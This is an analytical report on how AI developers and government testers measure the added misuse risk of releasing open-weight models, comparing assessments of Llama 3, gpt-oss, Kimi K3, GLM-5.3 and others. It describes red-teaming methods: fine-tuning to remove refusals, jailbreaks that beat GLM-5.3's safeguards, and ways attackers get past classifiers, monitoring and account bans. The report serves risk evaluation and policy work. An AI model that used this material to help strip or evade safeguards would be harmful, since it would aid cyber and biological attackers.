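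Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its current protections against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will not commit to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

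The new policy also has rules for using marginal risk as a justification. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and still wants to go ahead, partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
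- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. This procedure makes the argument more visible and prevents Anthropic from reporting a small marginal risk in place of a large absolute one. However, it doesn't set a level of absolute risk above which the argument is no longer acceptable.

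Competitors can also cause Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying development or deployment if necessary. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" refers to models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so the promise does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help with weapons.

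Competitor clauses are hardest to justify for harms that grow with each additional model or user. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which reaches more people if a second company also relaxes its safeguards. They also consider a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Adding a second such model would raise the chance to 1.99% if the two risks are independent. OpenAI's clause covers all the categories its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, where it matters little whether a malicious user could have turned to another company.

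### What EU and Californian rules require

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The rules in California and the EU give more detail on what a framework must cover than on how a company should choose its baseline.

In the EU, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The quoted passage does not prescribe a year or a set of tools for comparison. A company could therefore define its tiers against 2021 technology, as OpenAI does for biological and chemical threats, or against the models available today.

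The Code treats comparisons with other models differently for security and safety mitigations. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect a model from theft and unauthorised access. It exempts models that are less capable than at least one open-weight model, so the baseline moves as more capable open-weight models are released. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as refusals and filters, which affect what users can do with a model. Williams and colleagues find that the Code appears to let companies assess security risks relative to open models, but that it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks.

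A practical reason to treat the two differently is that someone capable of stealing a model's weights can almost certainly find and run a better model that is free to download. An ordinary chatbot user may not know that the better model exists or have the hardware to run it, so removing the chatbot's refusals could still give that user new help. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the security exemption matters only until publication, because nobody needs to steal them afterward.

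California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the passage METR quotes, the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. As in the EU, the developer chooses those thresholds.

The Californian act's definition of catastrophic risk contains a partial baseline. The definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use the exclusion for a recipe that is already in a textbook, but not for one available only from another company's model. The exclusion is close to the web-search baseline, but it applies only to information, so it is much less useful for judging a model that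 carries out a cyberattack by itself.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The framework's rules for accepting risk make no exception for a competitor's conduct, but OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, does. OpenAI describes the two documents as working together, so using the competitor clause in the *Preparedness Framework* would not by itself release it from its commitments in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

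General liability law may discourage companies from using these clauses even where AI rules allow them. Williams and colleagues suggest that if a company recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, it could find it especially hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the country and the kind of harm.

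### A proposal to match scrutiny to the closed frontier

The company frameworks and legal rules above were mostly written with closed models in mind. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues from Concordia AI (a Chinese AI safety organisation) and Z.AI (the developer of the GLM models) published a framework specifically for open-weight models near the frontier. They would decide how intensively to test a release based on how it compares with the best closed models.

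Closed frontier models keep improving, however, so a model that would require standard evaluations today might qualify for lighter checks a year later with the same capabilities. "Well below" the frontier also has no defined threshold. A developer could therefore have some influence over how much testing its own model receives.

The proposal limits this problem with "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. If a model crosses one, the developer should suspend or postpone the release, and the proposal makes no exception for cases where a closed model has already crossed it. For models in a yellow zone between this red zone and a green zone for full release, developers would use staged release, access for vetted researchers or an API.

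Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model can be judged with its monitoring and refusals in place, but an open-weight model has to be judged by the most a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning. They add that the threshold should depend on society's ability to absorb the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The same model could then be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable elsewhere, although a developer that publishes weights online cannot choose which countries receive them.

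## Which baselines have published release assessments used?

In its 2024 assessment of Llama 3, Meta compared people using the model with people using only the internet. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other AI models, and the main 2026 releases were also assessed against other models. Some developers have published weights without reporting any misuse baseline.

### Llama 3 against web search

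*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes two uplift studies of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. In both, the baseline was a person with internet access and no language model.

In the first study, which was about hacking, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

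In the second study, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had formal training and others had none. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and chance of success. Meta again found no significant uplift, and concluded that the release had a low risk of making such attacks more likely or more harmful.

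Because the baseline was web search, these results are more reassuring than similar results against a richer baseline would be. A model that adds nothing to a search engine will usually add nothing for someone who has both a search engine and a chatbot. Meta also measured what people could do with the model, whereas the later assessments described below only tested models.

However, "no significant uplift" does not rule out uplift. If a model raised the success rate on some task from 20% to 30%, about nine of 31 people would succeed instead of six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On the hacking tasks, everyone worked without the model first, so practice, tiredness or a slightly harder second task could also have affected the comparison. Meta gave the model useful tools but did not describe any further training for the attackers' tasks, which anyone with the weights could have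 done.

### Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen

Google's Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma*, relied on a moving baseline but did not measure misuse against it. The team argued that releasing Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall AI risk because larger systems were already accessible. For Gemma 2, later that year, Google tested hacking skills and listed the scores beside those of its closed Gemini models. For Gemma 3, in 2025, it used multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged the models' knowledge to be low. This finding about absolute capability doesn't show what the release added.

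DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper that reported no misuse baseline. A revised version, published in *Nature* eight months later, added safety tests and rated the model's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. Those tests measured how readily R1 gave harmful answers, not how much those answers would help an attacker. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with rivals on general abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and also reports no misuse baseline.

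Developers of open-weight models often reported how frequently a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because refusal rates describe the model as released, and attackers can change it. They cite the Llama 3 and Gemma reports as examples, though Meta's uplift studies went beyond refusals. In their own study, they tried to make the changes to gpt-oss that an attacker would make.

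### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The researchers studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions OpenAI published. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong technical infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train the released one much further. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to novices, few of whom would have these resources, so the researchers treated their results as closer to an upper limit on what novices could get from the model.

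They then fine-tuned the model as this attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning. To remove the refusals, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible at biology using a web browser and at hacking using a computer terminal. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they considered the model far from dangerous there and unlikely to get much closer through fine-tuning.

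The study compared gpt-oss with three groups of models and people:

- **Open-weight models.** These were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1, to estimate what R1 could do with a browser.
- **A closed model.** For biology they used a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. It represented the most an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.
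- **Human experts.** Their scores were available for some of the biology tests.

The study's reference point was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. Nobody in the study worked with only a search engine or the 2021 tools that the threshold refers to.

### The results in biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more. One of OpenAI's tests covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench tests whether it can identify why an experiment failed, using 52 protocols that experts wrote out from their own work. The fourth, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

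| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 without refusals | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon questions | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing |

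The Gryphon questions show why refusals are a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On ProtocolQA, even the fine-tuned model scored below the expert baseline of 54%.

The other open-weight models had no browser, so the closest comparison was with gpt-oss as released, also without a browser. In that comparison, Wallace and colleagues found that an existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

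SecureBio's analysis includes R1 but not Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was complete. The advantage of 3 to 5 points is therefore over only one open-weight model, and a stronger one may have been available at release.

### The results in hacking

For hacking, the only baseline was o3. The researchers used the ordinary version because it refused just 0.7% of the time. They trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3.

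The harder tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a chain of steps. Every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

The researchers tried several other forms of elicitation (getting a model's best performance in a test), including training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. The researchers also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

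Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so the researchers weren't surprised that extra training on hacking changed little.

### How the design affected the conclusion

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, though they used jailbreaks to get around the rivals' refusals on the Gryphon questions. An attacker could have fine-tuned R1 or Kimi K2 as well, so the study understates the open-weight baseline and overstates what gpt-oss added. If fine-tuning had raised R1's average on SecureBio's tests by four points, most or all of gpt-oss's advantage would have disappeared. This bias counts against OpenAI's own model, which makes the finding that gpt-oss added only a little in biology more convincing.

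Using o3 without refusals instead set a high closed baseline, because the public never had that version. Although gpt-oss scored below it, that result does not show how much gpt-oss added for people who could use only the public version of o3.

OpenAI could also have compared gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, a more capable system that it had released in July 2025 and treated as High capability in biology. Including it could have raised the closed baseline further and made the marginal risk look even smaller, but it would have helped readers judge absolute risk. The o3 scores show how a model below the High threshold performs, and ChatGPT Agent's scores would have shown the gap between gpt-oss and a model that OpenAI treated as above it.

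More worryingly, the researchers may not have got the most out of gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, were simple. They also did not try putting back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A well-funded attacker might have done better on all three. Unlike the use of untuned rivals, these limits may make the release look safer than it is.

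The hacking results support a narrower conclusion than the biology results. They include no open-weight comparison, so they don't measure what gpt-oss added beyond the models people could already download. Every tested model scored zero on the cyber ranges, which is good evidence that all of them were weak at long attacks but gives no way to rank them. The hacking case for release therefore rested on low absolute capability, which was reasonable in August 2025 but would not be for a stronger model.

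Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could raise it to dangerous levels even if each release added only a little.

### Kimi K3: a baseline from two governments

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and four closed models on tasks such as coding and office work. These comparisons help customers choose a model, but they don't estimate misuse.

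Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a misuse comparison on July 23, before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used both an open-weight and a closed baseline. The open-weight baseline was GLM-5.2, which the two government bodies considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. The closed baseline was a group of leading US models with their safeguards switched off.

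ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and the testers estimate it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

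Kimi K3's release added eight points on ExploitBench and six steps on the network when the baseline included only open-weight models, but it added nothing when the baseline also included closed models. UK AISI and CAISI described the results as preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the testers had less need to remove refusals for these tasks than OpenAI had with gpt-oss in biology.

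### GLM-5.3: different tests, different gaps

Z.ai's next model showed much larger gains in hacking. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports that this capability developed faster than the company had expected. It gives scores on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which measure how well models exploit them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
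|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher on CyberGym than every other model in Z.ai's comparison, including the closed ones. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another open-weight model, is only 1.2 points behind, so on this benchmark the release adds little even to an open-weight baseline. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 is 22 points ahead of Kimi K3 and 24 points behind Fable 5. An assessor could therefore use CyberGym to call the marginal risk negligible, or use ExploitBench to call the same release a large step for people who use open-weight models.

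The ExploitGym result also depends partly on speed. Z.ai converted the time limit using each model's typical output speed, so slower models could write less. When the limit rose from two hours to six, the number of tasks solved rose from 36 to 70 for Kimi K3 and from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3. The gap between them might be smaller than the table suggests for an attacker willing to wait longer than six hours.

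Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It did not use these comparisons to argue that immediate release was safe. The card gives test scores but no estimate of how much releasing the weights would increase harm, and no score at which Z.ai would have withheld them.

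### Kimi K3.1 Pro: with and without hacking data

Moonshot published a more informative comparison in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company found the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the training data and removed that material before the open release, but kept general coding tasks.

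Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the material. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores of two other open-weight models as well:

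| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

With the data removed, the model scores just below DeepSeek's, the best open-weight model in the comparison, so its release adds nothing over that baseline on this test. The version trained with the data would have added almost five points. The released version adds nearly 48 points over Moonshot's previous model. These comparisons are all compatible with Maier's observation that 81% is a high absolute score for a model anyone can download.

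Moonshot justified the release with a different baseline, closed models that had been public for at least three months. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind these models and that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking capability. This baseline moves as closed models improve, so a capability becomes acceptable in an open-weight model once closed models have offered it for a while. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare. But like other moving baselines, this one sets no limit on total capability, and it doesn't account for the closed models' safeguards.

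Later government tests supported part of Moonshot's claim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so a lag of more than three months looks plausible. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. So on these longer attacks, it did add to what people could already download, even though DeepSeek's model had scored higher on Moonshot's exploit test.

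The comparison with and without hacking data is also useful for judging elicitation. An attacker who trained the released model on similar material might recover some of the missing 9.5 points, so 81% may understate what the weights make possible. The cost of that training is unclear. Neither Maier nor Constantin reports a test in which Moonshot maliciously fine-tuned the released version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

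Both Chinese releases also make it less certain that the gpt-oss findings apply to newer models. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. In each case, post-training alone more than doubled the score on a test of exploiting software flaws. By contrast, OpenAI's extra training barely changed gpt-oss's hacking scores. The developers may have spent far more than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes using substantially more computing power for post-training than was used for K3. Even so, an assessor can no longer assume that further training will add little to a released model's hacking skills.

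### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1 and compared it mainly with other open-weight models, adding closed ones "for reference". The benchmarks cover coding, science and office work. Like those on Kimi K3's model card, they measure usefulness, so they are at best indirect evidence about misuse.

On DeepSWE, a coding test, Ergo solved 74.2% of tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%, so on that test Ergo adds nothing to an open-weight baseline that includes K3.1 Pro. On one of Amazon's internal coding tests, Ergo scored 65.4% and K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%. Ergo also took about 14 minutes per task on the Amazon test, compared with 22 for K3.1 Pro, and cost about 10% less. A faster or cheaper model could help attackers even if it scored no higher than the ones they already have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their study, which left out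 how easy each model was to run and fine-tune.

Publishing more than usefulness scores takes effort and can expose a company to criticism. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open-weight models. For example, critics could object to the 81% score in Moonshot's October figures, but they would have no comparable score from a developer that publishes only coding results.

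### The assessments side by side

The table includes reports without a misuse baseline. Except for Kimi K3, the assessor was the developer.

| Release | Baseline | Elicitation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2024 | Larger systems already accessible, without a misuse comparison | None for this comparison | Negligible effect on overall AI risk |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | People with internet access only | People used the model; search, papers and code tools in the weapons study | No significant uplift in hacking or in planning chemical and biological attacks |
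| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No misuse baseline in the original paper | None reported for misuse | None on marginal risk |
| Qwen3, 2025 | No misuse baseline | None reported for misuse | None on marginal risk |
| gpt-oss, biology, 2025 | Three open-weight models, o3 without refusals, and human experts | Malicious fine-tuning with web browsing | Small addition to open-weight models; generally at or below o3 |
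| gpt-oss, hacking, 2025 | o3 only | Malicious fine-tuning with a terminal and browser | Below o3; 0% for all models on cyber ranges without hints |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, tested by UK AISI and CAISI | GLM-5.2, and US closed models without safeguards | Limited set of hacking tests; no fine-tuning reported | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading closed models |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Benchmark runs at maximum reasoning effort | Large gains in exploiting flaws; weights delayed by two weeks |
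| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Closed models public for at least three months; open-weight models also tested | Versions with and without hacking data; three attempts per task | Behind those closed models; 81% on the exploit test |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, for usefulness | Ordinary capability benchmarks | First among US open-weight models on seven coding tests; no estimate of misuse from these tests |

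## Does a closed model with safeguards belong in the baseline?

Assessors who have included closed models in a baseline have mostly measured them without safeguards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with leading US models whose safeguards were off. These comparisons show what closed models can do, but an attacker gets only what the developer's service lets through, which could be most of that capability or almost none.

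### What stands between a closed model and an attacker

The closed model in Z.ai's comparison with GLM-5.3 scored 78% on ExploitBench. The journalists Baptista and Chen attribute that score to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. A criminal who signs up for Fable 5 gets the same underlying model with the safeguards on, so 78% is roughly the most they could achieve with it, and the real figure could be far lower.

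Several barriers can reduce what an attacker gets from a closed model:

| Barrier | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Jailbreaks can get round the training |
| Classifiers | Separate software screens requests and answers | A harmful request can look like legitimate work |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious patterns of use | The developer may notice only after an attack |
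| Account checks | Customers must give payment details or prove who they are | Criminals can steal or buy accounts |
| Bans | The developer closes an abuser's account | The abuser can return with another account |
| Restricted release | Only vetted organisations get the most capable version | Someone inside a vetted organisation can misuse or leak access |
| Price | The developer charges for use | With a stolen account, someone else pays |
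| Risk of being traced | Records link requests to an account | Attackers can hide their identity or live where police won't pursue them |

Few of these barriers remain once someone downloads a model. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the weights.

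In July CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But NIST (2026) noted that people who host such a model themselves can still get round its safeguards.

Price still matters after someone downloads an open-weight model, because they have to pay for computing, but these models can be cheaper to run than closed ones. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost.

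### Reasons to include closed models and reasons to discount them

Closed models belong in the baseline because attackers already use them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two reports in which Anthropic described attackers using its models for hacking operations, including an espionage campaign. An assessor who left closed models out would credit an open-weight release with help that some attackers already get from closed models.

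Safeguards against hacking are also especially hard to design. Anthropic explains that attackers and defenders use many of the same abilities, and that it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many of these defenders. Anthropic invites security researchers to report any jailbreaks they find in Fable 5, so it evidently expects some to exist.

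However, attackers cannot rely on a closed model as they can on a model stored on their own computer. A criminal group that builds its operation around a chatbot can lose access overnight, and its requests leave records. Anthropic could describe the attacks that Saxe mentions because the requests passed through its servers. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. Continuous, private access matters much more for that kind of work than for asking a single question.

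A jailbreak's success rate doesn't directly show how much help an attacker can get. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching an attacker at each step, and being caught once ends the attempt. The attacker would complete a 32-step attack, the length of the simulated one in the Kimi K3 tests, only about 3% of the time. But retries help the attacker. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and nothing limits the number of tries, an attacker who tries 30 times has a 79% chance of at least one success. Bans and account checks are useful partly because they make retrying harder.

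The earlier invented example can show how large the discount should be. In that example, attackers succeed in 20% of attempts with the best existing open-weight model, 24% with the new release and 40% with the closed model without safeguards. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which attackers get the closed model's full help. In the other attempts they fall back on the best open-weight model they have. The release improves only this fallback, so:

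> added by the release = (1 − *p*) × (success with the new model − success with the best existing open-weight model)

| Attempts in which attackers get the closed model's full help (*p*) | Success without the release | Success with the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 10% | 22% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

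When *p* is 10%, the success rate without the release is 22%, the same as the example's figure for the closed model as served. The release then adds 3.6 points instead of the two calculated earlier, because that calculation assumed that attackers use only one tool. An assessor who puts the unguarded closed model in the baseline assumes that *p* is 100%.

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt to use the closed model has no consequences for the attacker. Someone who fears being traced may never try, and someone barred from the service can't use it, so *p* is zero for them.

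### GovAI's three conditions

Williams and colleagues at GovAI wrote their three conditions for a company that wants to lower its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's. The conditions also help test the claim that an open-weight release is harmless because a closed model is already available.

**Attackers know about the other model.** GovAI questions this assumption because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. Attackers may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Most attackers have heard of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they also need to know a way past the safeguards that still works, and developers can block the ones they discover.

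GovAI thinks switching between models probably takes little money or effort in most cases, but can take a lot when a model needs substantial computing power or is difficult to set up. It expects moving from a closed model to an open one to be relatively difficult. This reduces the risk from a large open-weight release, since some people who use a chatbot's website will never manage to run the model themselves. For attackers who can run it, the release makes attacks easier if getting past the closed model's safeguards and replacing their account after every ban would take much more money or effort than running the open-weight model, even if the closed model is more capable.

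GovAI considers it likely that attackers would gain from using a closed model and an open-weight model together, and safeguards on the closed model make this even more likely. An attacker might use the closed model for the parts of a job that look harmless and the open-weight model for the parts that the closed one refuses. The open-weight model can therefore add risk even if it is worse at every part of the job, and comparing the two models' scores would miss this.

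GovAI does not claim the list is complete. It also notes that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, which makes it hard to judge whether another company's are equivalent.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, about five months after announcing the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a study that compared safeguards as well as capability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

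In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then examined whether an open-weight model had acquired similar skills. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. They also ran simulated tests in which attackers tried to get round a model's safeguards with simple techniques. The attackers succeeded against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

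The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. They added that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

The result for Claude matters more to the choice of baseline than the result for GLM-5.3. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its refusals, so even a much lower bypass rate would not have limited what a skilled attacker could do with it. But if simple techniques rarely work on leading closed models, *p* is close to zero for attackers who know only those techniques. GLM-5.3 therefore gives them nearly its full advantage over earlier open-weight models. If the baseline were instead the best closed models without safeguards, GLM-5.3 would add little or nothing.

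The same distinction affects estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well on an index from the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This is a lag in capability, but attackers could not sign up for Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first model with such skills that many of them could use freely.

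Other organisations' tests support the finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking:

- CAISI published its own assessment on September 17, 12 days before Anthropic's. According to Fasano and colleagues, it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.
- Irregular, an AI security research firm, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.
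- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30. It found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores for the two models.

These results make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3's capability as a competitor's exaggeration. However, they are not evidence that Claude's safeguards work, and how heavily to discount closed models depends on that part of the study.

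### The dispute over the findings

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells closed models, and Z.ai offers cheaper models. A finding that the cheaper models lack safeguards could win Anthropic customers or encourage rules that burden its competitors. Anthropic also tested its own safeguards, which it knows far better than an outsider. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', especially under competitive pressure.

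This interest doesn't make the findings wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it. Claude is harder to check because outside testers have to attack a live service, which may change during the test or ban their accounts.

The study recorded no successful attacks on Claude, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If testers make 50 attempts and all fail, the rate could be as high as about 6%, using the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. Even a very large number of failures with simple techniques is weak evidence of how an expert would do after spending weeks looking for a new one. The study is therefore better evidence about casual attackers than about well-resourced ones.

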